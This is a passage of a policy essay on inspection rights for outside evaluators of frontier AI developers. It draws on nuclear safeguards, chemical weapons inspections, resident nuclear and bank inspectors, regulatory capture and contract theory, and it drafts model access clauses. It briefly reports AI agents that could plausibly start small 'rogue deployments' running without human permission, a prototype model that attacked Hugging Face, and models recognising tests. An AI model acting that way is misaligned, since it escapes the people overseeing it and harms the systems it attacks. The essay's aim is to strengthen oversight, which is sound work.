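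The biggest difference is the FDA's power over companies. It can fine a company up to $250,000 for violating its study requirements, and the fines can double every month up to a total of $10 million in one proceeding. The maximum would have been about a day and a half of sales for Vioxx, which earned Merck more than $2.5 billion a year. The more serious threat is that a company in violation may not legally ship the drug at all. Merck withdrew Vioxx voluntarily, but the FDA could have acted if it hadn't.

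*Certified Safe* (2024) argued for seriously considering a similar system for frontier AI, in which developers would need a regulator's approval. Without such a system, an evaluator has only the powers the developer grants by contract. Developers are unlikely to let a private evaluator withdraw their main product, but they may accept the sixth term above, which does not affect current users but stops the developer from expanding access. The restriction also takes effect without a lawsuit if the developer must get the evaluator's written confirmation before each expansion. Otherwise, the evaluator might learn about a missed deadline only after the developer had given the model to another million people.

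## Open-ended inspection: lessons from nuclear, chemical and resident inspectors

Continuing duties work only if the developer notices a problem and reports it. An inspector can look for problems that the developer has missed or would rather hide. Nuclear safeguards, the chemical weapons ban, and the American practice of stationing inspectors inside nuclear plants and banks all give inspectors rights broad enough to cover things nobody could list in advance. Inspectors have used some of these rights every working day and have never used others.

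### The buildings Iraq didn't declare

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Under its standard agreement of 1972, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), a state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. But routine inspectors could see only records and "strategic points", agreed places in declared facilities where they could measure or watch the material.

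The amount of inspection also depended on what the state had declared. A facility with no more than five effective kilograms of material (a weight adjusted for enrichment) could get only one routine inspection a year. For a larger non-reactor plant that handled plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, the annual limit was 450 person-days or 30√*E* person-days, whichever was greater, where *E* is the number of effective kilograms. A plant with 400 effective kilograms could therefore get up to 600 person-days. An undeclared building got no inspection time, even if it was across the road from a declared plant. An AI agreement has the same flaw if it gives evaluators more time only for models that the developer rates as risky.

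Iraq had accepted these safeguards. Thome (1992), a former member of the IAEA team that investigated Iraq after the Gulf War, wrote that the agency had known only what it learned from inspecting the Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. The declared areas covered little more than a quarter of the site. In an oral history published by PNNL, a US government laboratory, a participant recalls that inspectors visited only two or three facilities, under heavy escort. Earth banks 30 to 40 metres high surrounded the site.

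After the Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers, and they uncovered a secret weapons programme, partly housed in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. Iraq had been enriching uranium with calutrons, electromagnetic machines that the United States had used in the Second World War and then abandoned as inefficient. A list of modern enrichment methods would not have included them.

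According to a later IAEA article, Iraq could not have carried out most of its secret work at Tuwaitha if the agency had already had the access rights it gained afterwards. That is plausible, but Iraq also built facilities elsewhere, and a government that expected inspectors to enter any building at Tuwaitha would presumably have moved more of the work away.

### North Korea refuses a special inspection

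The 1972 agreement already had a provision for unforeseen situations. If the IAEA considered a state's information inadequate, it could ask for a special inspection, with access to additional information or places. But it could get this access only "in agreement with the State". If they disagreed, the IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of member governments, could order the state to act when the Board judged the matter essential and urgent.

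The IAEA tested this power in North Korea. According to an IAEA fact sheet, the plutonium and waste that North Korea had declared didn't match the agency's own analysis, which suggested that there was undeclared plutonium. The agency asked to visit two sites that seemed to store nuclear waste. North Korea refused, saying they were military installations, according to a United Nations account.

The agency's head made a formal request on 9 February 1993, and the Board backed him on 25 February. On 12 March, North Korea gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April, the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and referred the matter to the Security Council.

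Inspectors never got into the two sites, but the special inspection did produce a formal finding of non-compliance within 51 days, because the agreement gave the Board a role when a state refused. A private AI evaluator who is refused access usually has no such board to go to, and may not even be free to disclose the refusal.

The routine checks were also essential, because the IAEA knew that something was missing only from measuring material that North Korea had declared. The measurements couldn't show where to look, but American satellite images, which the Board saw in February 1993, pointed to the two sites. An evaluator with the right to investigate anything, but no regular work inside the company and no outside sources, would struggle to know what to ask for.

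### What the Additional Protocol changed

In 1997, the Board approved a Model Additional Protocol, which states adopt on top of their existing agreements.

| | Standard agreement, 1972 | Additional Protocol, 1997 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the state declares | Nuclear material and the facilities that hold it | Also fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, every building on a nuclear site, some manufacturing and exports, and plans for the next ten years |
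| Where inspectors may go | Strategic points, for routine inspections | Any place on a nuclear site, other declared locations and, to take environmental samples, any location the agency names |
| Notice | 24 hours or a week for most routine visits, and none for some | 24 hours, or two hours for a place on a site that inspectors are already visiting |
| New methods | Any objective method shown to be technically feasible | The same, but the Board must also agree, after the agency consults the state |

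The wider declarations let the IAEA check whether a state's account is complete as well as correct. If a satellite image shows a building that isn't on the map of the site, the agency can ask about it. The AI equivalent would be a list of every model in training or internal use, every large computing job, and the developer's plans for the next year, whether or not the developer thinks any of it is risky.

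The Protocol calls the new visits "complementary access". Inspectors must give their reasons in writing. If they have found an inconsistency, the state gets a chance to explain it first, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. The agency can use its new rights while the two sides work out any detailed arrangements. This last rule is worth copying because a developer could otherwise delay access for months by negotiating over procedures.

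Environmental sampling is the most powerful of the methods. An inspector wipes a cloth over a surface, and a laboratory checks the cloth for tiny particles of uranium or plutonium and measures their composition. In 2003, Iran let inspectors take samples at the Kalaye Electric workshop only after extensive renovation. The samples still contained particles of highly enriched uranium that didn't fit Iran's account.

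The Protocol restricts new inspection methods more than the older agreement does. States gave inspectors access to many more places, but in return kept more control over what inspectors could do there. The Board's approval of a new method applies to every state that has adopted the Protocol, so the agency doesn't have to renegotiate each agreement. For sites the agency has picked itself, the state must also agree to the method. The Board can also amend the lists of activities and equipment that states must report, on the advice of a group of experts, and the changes take effect four months later.

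The speed of this arrangement depends on the Board. The Protocol mentions wide-area sampling, which could reveal secret nuclear plants through particles in the air, water or soil across a whole region, but forbids it until the Board approves the method. Almost three decades later, the Board doesn't appear to have done so. AI evaluators need their equivalent of the Board to decide within days, and a default outcome that takes effect automatically if it doesn't.

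Under "managed access", a state may ask for arrangements that protect commercial information or details that would help others build weapons, for example by covering a control panel. The arrangements must still let inspectors establish that nothing undeclared is going on. If the state can't provide access to certain locations, it has to make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency another way.

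Under American rules, a private company has four hours to say whether it consents after the government tells it that the IAEA wants access, according to a copy of the rule on LegalFix. AI developers often say that outside access takes weeks to arrange. The eCFR's *Scope and conduct of complementary access* requires IAEA inspectors to work in the "least intrusive manner" consistent with their purpose.

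States adopted the Protocol slowly. According to an IAEA booklet, 64 states had signed it by September 2002, five years after the Board approved it, but only 27 were applying it. States can also stop applying it. Iran began applying the Protocol in 2016 and suspended it in February 2021 on its parliament's orders, after almost three years of American sanctions, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

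### A chemical ban broader than its inspections

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any chemical intended for use as a weapon counts as a chemical weapon, even if the Convention doesn't list it, as WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) explains. For example, the Convention allows chlorine for cleaning water but bans its use in a bomb.

Inspectors can't base routine inspections on intentions, so the Convention also lists chemicals in three schedules. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the treaty, has separate inspection rules for each schedule and for large producers of unlisted organic chemicals. The threshold for declaring these unlisted-chemical plants is generally 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes for chemicals that contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine.

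This system has worked well for the chemical weapons that states declared. They declared about 72,000 tonnes, and the OPCW finished destroying all of it in 2023, according to SIPRI's *Chemical weapons and security threats*.

Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents in the 1970s and 1980s. One of them, Vil Mirzayanov, revealed the programme in 1992 and published chemical structures in 2008. The agents were still not on any of the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules in March 2018, when attackers used one against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. The attack was illegal anyway, because the convention's ban didn't depend on the schedules. But the declaration thresholds were set for plant-scale production, and Novichok can kill in milligram doses. Nobody had to declare a laboratory that made small amounts of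 it, and routine inspectors had no reason to visit one.

Member states agreed in November 2019 to add Novichok agents to the schedules, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. Less than three months later, in August, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The OPCW found a nerve agent that was similar in structure to the new entries but not covered by the updated schedules.

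Governments had a legitimate reason not to list these agents sooner, since anyone could learn from a public schedule which structures work. A list of dangerous AI capabilities poses the same problem on a smaller scale, and its drafters can put the sensitive parts in a confidential schedule. Updating a list more often would have helped with Salisbury but not with Navalny, and only a right to investigate that doesn't depend on the list covers both cases.

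### The challenge inspection that nobody requests

The Convention does contain such a right. Any member state can request a challenge inspection of any place in another member state, and the other state can't refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. This is a clever default because the inspection goes ahead if the Council can't decide.

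The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country, but it can take up to another 108 hours to let the team into the site. During the inspection, the state can cover equipment, remove sensitive papers and log off computers. It can also limit inspectors to a certain number of rooms or buildings, but the inspectors choose which ones.

No state had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). No state had requested the Chemical Weapons Convention's other special procedure, an investigation of alleged use, either. Inspectors instead went on ad hoc missions to countries including Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. After the Salisbury poisoning, for example, Britain invited them to confirm the poison's identity.

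The most likely reason is that a state making a challenge has to accuse another government publicly and perhaps reveal intelligence, and if the inspectors find nothing, it will have cleared the government it accused. The OPCW's staff don't have these problems, but its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) points out that they aren't allowed to start an investigation. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection in 2018 instead of launching airstrikes. An inspection would have been easier to defend legally, though Syria would have had up to five days to prepare.

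The threat of a challenge inspection may have deterred some governments, but nobody can measure that. The lesson for AI agreements is to let the evaluator start inspections, make them a routine part of the job, and avoid wording that makes each request an accusation. If an evaluator investigates something the agreement doesn't list every month, another such investigation won't suggest that the developer is dishonest.

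An inspection right also becomes harder to use when nobody uses it. The OPCW reported that 51 member states had not named the airports or other points where a team could enter, and 107 had not provided the radio frequencies its inspectors would need. Only three-quarters either had issued or promised two-year visas or didn't require them. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported in November that the organisation was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States hadn't paid. An AI evaluator can ask for a year's funding in advance, and for working accounts and passes before anyone needs them.

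### Inspectors who never leave

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. An NRC rule, 10 CFR 50.70, requires the plant's owner to give them office space and "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Inspectors must still follow the rules on security and radiation. The owner must also ensure that its staff don't tell one another an inspector is coming, unless the inspector asks them to.

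This is a legally binding staff parity clause, and it is decades older than the AI versions. Unlike most of them, it also bans warnings. In an AI company, the equivalent would be hiding the evaluator's searches from the teams she is examining.

Large American banks also have resident examiners, from the Federal Reserve or the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). Both systems have run long enough to show what on-site inspectors find and miss.

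There is good evidence that supervision changes behaviour. In 1983, the office that supervised savings institutions in several southern states moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its staff left rather than move. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche, economists at the Federal Reserve, found that institutions in the region then received fewer examinations, took more risks and failed more often. The move had nothing to do with the institutions' condition, so it comes close to an experiment.

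In 2010, NRC inspectors concluded that the Fort Calhoun nuclear plant in Nebraska was not ready for a severe flood. The owner disagreed but improved the plant's defences, and the Missouri River flooded the site the following summer. The old defences might have held, since the water stayed below the worst level the inspectors had considered.

The problems inspectors missed are more instructive for someone worried about surprises. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only about a centimetre of steel lining was holding in the high-pressure coolant. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, found that resident inspectors had known of signs of leaks and corrosion but hadn't recognised their importance or fully passed them on. Unfettered access let the inspectors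 see the evidence, but nobody expected corrosion of that kind to move so fast.

Something similar happened at Wells Fargo, where employees under pressure to meet sales targets opened perhaps two million accounts without customers' permission. The OCC's own review in 2017 found that examiners had learned in early 2010 of 700 internal complaints about sales incentives and had not followed them up properly. The scandal became public in 2016.

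In both cases, inspectors had seen the first hints years earlier in ordinary paperwork. An AI evaluator based at the company could just as easily record a strange transcript as a known bug. One remedy is to send a monthly sample of the resident evaluators' unexplained observations to colleagues who work elsewhere and haven't heard the company's explanation.

### Capture

People who work beside a company's staff every day may start to see things the company's way, a problem economists call capture. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision. His confidential 2009 report described examiners who deferred to the banks. One employee told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." The report relied on interviews, so it shows that insiders recognised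 the problem but not how often it changed a decision.

Larger studies suggest that auditors' reports are affected by how familiar they are with a site and by who pays them. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill studied nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply global brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when they had audited the factory before and when the factory paid for the audit. Some factories may have improved between visits, although the researchers tried to allow for such differences.

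Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment in Gujarat, India, with industrial plants that normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so a drafter who copies only the central fund may see a smaller improvement.

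Capture can occur even when inspectors aren't seeking jobs in the industry they oversee. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues compared federal and state supervisors, who take turns examining the same American banks, and found that federal supervisors downgraded banks about twice as often. The researchers found no evidence that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped to work for banks later, but did find signs that these supervisors worried more about the local economy. The NRC's inspector general similarly concluded that the agency had let Davis-Besse run for some weeks past the shutdown date its staff first wanted, in large part to spare the owner expense. An AI evaluator may likewise hesitate to delay a release that everyone around them has been working towards.

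On this evidence, Anthropic's jointly funded partnership with Accenture carries more risk of capture than one in which the evaluator takes no money from the developer. METR's team at Anthropic still risks capture through familiarity.

Rotation is the usual answer to that risk. The NRC limits resident inspectors to seven years at one plant and then moves them to another, so it keeps their expertise. The OPCW limits most staff to seven years in the organisation, and reports that this makes it hard to maintain the right mix of skills. Since November 2024 its head has been able to rehire former inspectors, with a "noticeable positive impact". An evaluator should therefore rotate people between developers rather than out of the profession. Seven years would be far too long in AI, but someone who leaves after three months may have only just learned where everything is. Eighteen months, with a few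 months' overlap between people, seems a reasonable starting point.

### What AI leaves behind for an inspector

Several proposals would apply these regimes to AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes trial inspections of data centres in a later phase of an international agency's work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty that combines satellite and other intelligence with features of IAEA safeguards that encourage insiders to report. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) bases its framework partly on the IAEA's practice of checking that declarations are both correct and complete.

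Critics object that AI can't supply the physical evidence on which these regimes depend. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that arms inspectors rely on measurements experts can check against objective standards. No comparable method can detect a harmful AI outcome in advance, and research into models' internals doesn't yet provide evidence that all experts would accept. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) warns that an "IAEA for AI" that doesn't solve this problem would copy the institution without its ability to establish facts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that the hardware is also harder to track, since chips aren't radioactive and border detectors can't pick them up.

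The critics are right about capabilities. The mass of a plutonium sample doesn't depend on who weighs it, but a model's score depends on the prompt, the tools and whether the model recognises the test. Their case is weaker for conduct. An inspector can use records to establish whether a training run took place, who approved it and whether the monitoring was on, though those records have weaknesses too.

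| Nuclear evidence | Nearest AI equivalent | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accounts of nuclear material | Logs of chip-hours, by purpose | The developer writes the log |
| Seals on containers | Digital fingerprints of stored records | They reveal later edits, but not what the developer left out at the start |
| Particles on a wall | Old transcripts, agents' messages, staff chat | Anyone with the right permissions can delete them |
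| Satellite images | Construction, cooling and power use at data centres | They show how much computing goes on, but not what it produces |

The digital fingerprints, which programmers call hashes, take so little effort to produce that any agreement could include them. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one letter of the file changes the code. The developer could send the evaluator a hash of each day's logs without showing her the logs. If she needs to read them six months later, she can use the hashes to check that nobody has altered them.

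The notice periods don't carry over directly to AI, because digital evidence can be destroyed much faster than physical evidence. Iran couldn't remove every particle from Kalaye Electric in months of building work, but an engineer can delete a folder in seconds. Two hours' notice gives a developer plenty of time to stop a computing job, even though it would be short for hiding a centrifuge. For anything digital, the evaluator needs standing access that can be used without warning, through a secure channel already in place. Where some notice is unavoidable, the developer's duty to preserve records should begin when it receives the notice.

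### Why anyone agrees to it

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that countries accept nuclear safeguards partly in exchange for civilian nuclear technology. A leading AI developer already has the technology, so nobody can offer it the same bargain. Nuclear plants and banks have no real choice about inspection, because they can't operate without a licence or a charter. The European Commission's powers over AI models are closer to that arrangement, but an American evaluator working under contract has to offer the developer something in return for access.

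Developers could have a few incentives to accept inspection. Customers such as hospitals and banks could insist on inspected models, insurers could charge less for them, and governments could buy only from developers that accept inspection. A developer worried about its rivals might accept inspection if they do too. These incentives are weaker than a licence and can disappear quickly, as they did for Iran. A fixed term and a long notice period for withdrawal would at least keep a developer from ending inspections as soon as they become awkward.

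Trade secrets are the other obstacle. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* recounts that the American pharmaceutical industry, afraid of losing its trade secrets, lobbied in the 1990s against an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention. That treaty still has no formal verification. Chemical companies, by contrast, helped to shape the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection rules and supported the treaty. This is a good reason to work out managed access with AI developers' security staff early, before positions are fixed.

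### An inspection clause

An agreement could adapt the most useful terms as follows:

> (1) The Evaluator may examine any model, record, system or activity of the Developer that could bear on whether a model might cause serious harm, even if no schedule lists it.
>
> (2) Each month the Evaluator shall examine the records of at least ten internal projects, chosen at random, without notifying the project teams.
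>
> (3) If the Evaluator's standing access does not cover something, the Developer shall provide access within 24 hours of a written request that gives reasons, and shall preserve all related records from the moment it receives the request. The request stands unless the Review Panel stops it within 12 hours.
>
> (4) The Developer may control how the Evaluator sees trade secrets and personal data, but shall enable the Evaluator to answer its question by other means. The Evaluator may choose 60 withheld items each quarter and have a cleared person read them in full.
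>
> (5) The Evaluator may use a new method ten working days after describing it to the Review Panel, unless the Panel finds that it is unsafe or cannot work.
>
> (6) No person shall serve as a resident evaluator at the Developer for more than 18 months at a time.

The first term serves the same purpose as the chemical ban, and the second provides the routine work that produces leads. If one of the developer's 200 internal projects has a serious problem, ten random checks a month would have a 46% chance of reaching that project within a year, and twenty a month would have a 72% chance. These figures are upper limits on the chance of finding the problem, because inspectors may reach the project without recognising what is wrong, as Davis-Besse showed.

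The sample in the fourth term is modeled on chemical inspections, where the host limits how many rooms inspectors can enter but the inspectors choose which ones. If 5% of the withheld items had no good reason to be secret, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. The developer can still protect nearly everything it withholds, but has a strong incentive not to withhold items without good reason.

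A developer may object that the first term allows fishing expeditions. To some extent it does, because nobody can describe an unforeseen capability in a search request. The stated purpose, the written reasons and the panel's power to stop a request limit how far inspectors can go. The developer should have a say in choosing the panel but should not be able to dismiss its members. At least one member needs to be available at weekends, because a 12-hour limit won't work if requests sent on Friday night go unread until Monday.

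## Changes, disputes and publication after signing

A review panel can settle an argument about one request in 12 hours, but a surprise often leads to disputes over the agreement itself. The evaluator may want a longer stay or a new subject, and the developer may want to drop a check that has become awkward. Later, they may disagree about what the public can read.

### Incomplete contracts

Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't settle what should happen in every possible event, and almost every contract is incomplete. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart divided the rights over an asset into specific rights, which the contract assigns, and residual rights, which cover everything else and normally belong to the asset's owner. In *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990), Hart and John Moore defined ownership solely as the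 power to exclude other people from the asset.

An AI developer has that power over its model. A more detailed contract leaves less to the developer, but it can't cover a capability that nobody has thought of. A drafter worried about such capabilities should therefore spend less time predicting them and more time on who decides when the contract doesn't cover something.

In most voluntary agreements, the developer decides whether the auditor's access changes after signing. During METR's assessment of research at Anthropic in autumn 2026, the company could decline individual requests, Brinsa reports. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety work, according to Bot Mutiny. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this. The check may come back, since Anthropic wants embedded evaluators to monitor compute allocation,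 but the company will probably decide when.

Grossman and Hart's theory also predicts that, even before any dispute, people will invest less in work that depends on an asset somebody else controls, because the owner can later shut them out or demand better terms. An evaluator that might lose access in March has little reason to spend January building tests that work only with one developer's internal tools. It will probably use the tests it already has, which are the least likely to catch something new.

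In the standard theory, the two sides can renegotiate. If access is worth $9 million to one side and costs the other $5 million, they should be able to agree on a price in between. But most of the benefit of an AI evaluation goes to the public, which takes no part in the negotiation, and a nonprofit evaluator can't pay millions to see training records.

### What a refusal costs

Suppose giving access would cost a company 5 million dollars in staff time and weaker secrecy. Refusing has a 20% chance of costing it 10 million later, perhaps because a large customer leaves. The expected cost of refusing is 2 million, so the company refuses.

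Now add a term that stops the company from releasing the model until it has given access, and suppose that waiting would cost it 8 million. Refusing has become more expensive than agreeing, so the company agrees. In general, a company that cares only about money will give access if

*H* + *pL* > *C*,

where *H* is the cost of the hold on release, *p* is the chance of a later loss, *L* is the size of that loss and *C* is the cost of giving access. In the example, *pL* is 2 million and *C* is 5 million, so the hold has to cost the company more than 3 million.

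The cost of refusing depends on how long the hold lasts. If the 8 million represents 20 days at 400,000 dollars a day, a hold that lapses after a week costs only 2.8 million. Adding the expected loss brings the total to 4.8 million, so the company will refuse and wait for the hold to lapse.

An unexpected discovery can also make access more expensive for the company. If the records would reveal a valuable new training method, showing them might cost the company 12 million, and it would refuse even if that meant a 20-day hold. A penalty that is large enough for ordinary requests can therefore be too small when the evaluator has found something new. A hold that lasts until access begins avoids this problem, because the company can't wait it out.

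For a model the developer never meant to release, such as the prototype that attacked Hugging Face, the hold has to apply to new users, tools and permissions instead.

A strong hold over the company can also give the evaluator too much power. If refusing a request would cost the company 10 million, it will agree to a useless one that costs 9 million. Simply giving the evaluator the residual control right would therefore create a new problem, which is the main argument for having a third party rule on contested requests.

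### Six tools for changing the terms

| Tool | What it adds | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Review dates | A regular occasion to update the terms | The surprise may come the day after a review |
| Reopening on request | Talks soon after a surprise | The developer can listen politely and say no |
| Quick expert rulings | A decision that doesn't need the developer's consent | The experts may lack the knowledge or independence to decide well |
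| Access that continues during a dispute | No reward for delay | The evaluator may see something that the experts later decide it shouldn't have |
| Stated consequences of refusal | A reason to obey a ruling | A penalty may be too small, or too harsh to use |
| Notice of withdrawal | Time to finish work and warn others | The agreement still ends |

A developer can easily agree to the first two because neither requires it to change anything. The UNIDROIT Principles, a set of model rules for international commercial contracts, show how to make reopening more useful. When unexpected events fundamentally upset the balance of a contract, the disadvantaged party can ask to renegotiate, but it can't stop performing just because it has asked. If the talks fail, either side can go to court, and the court can adapt the contract or end it. The prospect of a ruling gives both sides a reason to negotiate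 seriously.

A court would usually be too slow for an AI evaluation. British construction law has a faster procedure, created because builders were going bankrupt while they waited for disputed payments. Either side can refer a dispute to an adjudicator at any time, and the adjudicator normally has 28 days to decide. The parties must comply with the decision immediately, but can still take the dispute to court afterwards. This procedure suits disputes in which delay does more harm than an occasional mistake. Even 28 days is too long here, since it would use up an entire evaluation of 20 business days. Five business days is a more sensible limit for changes to an AI agreement, and urgent requests can use the 12-hour procedure.

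An evaluator that already has access should keep it during a dispute. For example, if the parties disagree about whether an evaluation of cyberattacks can extend to persuasion, the evaluator should keep its accounts and continue working. New access is harder to settle because disclosing a trade secret can't be undone. As a compromise, the evaluator could view the disputed material under supervision, without copying it, until the experts rule. The developer should have to preserve the material whichever way they rule.

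The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June 1993, one day before it would have taken effect, after talks with the United States. The notice period gave other governments time to act, though it didn't solve the underlying problem. An AI developer that can withdraw from an audit agreement without notice can respond to a worrying finding by ending the evaluation before anyone outside hears about it.

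The tools work best together:

> (1) The parties must review this Agreement every three months, and either may propose a change at any time. If they do not agree within five working days, the Review Panel must decide within five more.
>
> (2) Until the Panel decides, the Evaluator keeps its existing access and may view disputed material under supervision. The Developer must preserve that material.
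>
> (3) If the Developer does not comply with a decision within three working days, it must not release the model concerned, or give that model new users, tools or permissions, until the Developer complies. The Evaluator may publish the fact of the refusal.
>
> (4) Either party may withdraw on 90 days' public notice. The Evaluator may complete any inquiry begun before the notice.

The Panel's three outsiders could delay a product worth billions, a power developers may object to. They could use it only after the developer had ignored a decision, and the developer could end the delay the same day by complying. The parties can also limit the Panel to changes that serve the agreement's stated purpose, so that it can't invent new duties.

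### Depending on the next invitation

An evaluator that wants to work with a developer again has to consider how the developer will react to its report. METR has been unusually frank about this. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in which METR examined whether AI agents inside those companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that agents plausibly could start small rogue deployments but couldn't make them highly robust against attempts to stop them.

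The companies had no right to approve the final report, which METR considers a meaningful improvement on some earlier arrangements. But a company could leave unannounced until it approved the use of its non-public information, so readers can't tell from the list of participants whether a fifth company joined and then left.

METR says its need for strong working relationships influenced this exit option and some smaller decisions. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim because the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment. METR stands by its conclusions and wants future assessments to have clearer standards for disclosure.

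Each of these decisions is reasonable on its own, since any careful evaluator drops weak and marginal claims. But an evaluator may demand stronger evidence for unflattering claims than for flattering ones without noticing. Evidence of unforeseen capabilities is especially easy to lose this way, because the first sign may be a single odd transcript on a subject outside the agreed questions, which is neither solid evidence nor obviously relevant. An evaluator can keep a private file of omitted claims and ask a colleague who has no dealings with the developer to review it.

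AEF-1 is the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independence. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, the standard dates from December 2025, and Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. Under AEF-1, the developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest. A checklist covers, for example, whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. The Forum lists METR, Transluce and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio as early adopters.

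Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the AEF-1 standard has many loopholes. Its question about employment covers only current jobs, so it misses pending offers and people who have recently left the company. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors to disclose competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 doesn't expressly bar control by a competitor. His example is Goodfire, which is assessing OpenAI and took an investment from Anthropic in 2025. He acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

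His more fundamental objection is that AEF-1 can't address how the prospect of future access can influence current evaluations. He imagines an evaluator who writes a favourable report partly because he fears that the company won't invite him back, which no specific question on the checklist would detect.

After an earlier post of his, people involved in the Forum pointed him to AEF-1, which led him to write the new one. METR's conduct partly answers him. One member of its team at Anthropic had been discussing a job there and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work, although the answer on the checklist was still "No". It also disclosed that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. AEF-1's general duty to disclose conflicts arguably covers both matters, but it is easier to overlook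 than a direct question.

Disclosure gives readers reason to be careful, but it doesn't make the evaluator any less dependent, so Bak-Coleman is right about the limits of a checklist that evaluators complete themselves. The Forum's letter on embedded evaluators goes further and calls for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. Neither would stop a developer from declining to renew an agreement. Agreements could renew automatically each year unless the developer gives the Review Panel written reasons, which the evaluator may publish. A stronger solution would be for an outside body to choose the evaluator, as the researchers did for pollution auditors in Gujarat.

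### What companies do with findings

An evaluator can risk its relationship with a company to report a problem and still see no public response. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), from the Belfer Center at Harvard's Kennedy School, examined 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. It identified 1,120 findings about frontier models. It classified 211 of these as adverse results that could pose a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks, and 179 met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179, or 86%, it found no specific and proportionate public response from the company.

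Companies may have done more than this suggests. A response counted only if it was a specific measure, such as a new safeguard, that the company had documented publicly and explicitly attributed to the finding. A company that quietly fixed a problem would therefore appear to have done nothing. However, outsiders can't check whether quiet fixes work, and other developers can't learn from them.

The researchers found a documented policy response to 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one involved binding action.

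The study may also miss the findings that matter most for unforeseen capabilities. Its 211 adverse findings concern hazards that developers' frameworks cover, so it might not include a finding about something no framework covers. Such a finding would also not lead to any of the safeguards that frameworks attach to known risks.

An access agreement can require the developer to respond in writing to every serious finding, including one that no framework covers. For example, the developer might have 15 working days to describe a fix and set a date for it, or to explain why it plans to do nothing. The evaluator could repeat its test after the fix. This requirement wouldn't force the developer to act, but it would leave a record that a board or regulator could use.

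### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

Publication caused the most trouble in one of the deepest outside assessments so far. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of the data, which included metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts of a future model's metrics.

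Anthropic also told METR when models had become available to most of its employees, so METR could place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. METR worked only from records and interviews. It did not ask for access to the unreleased models, and Anthropic did not offer it.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. It roughly guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. This estimate does not settle whether Anthropic crossed its own factor-of-two threshold. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, adds that METR's team had some internal disagreements. The researchers found no bottleneck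 to progress, such as a shortage of computing power or data.

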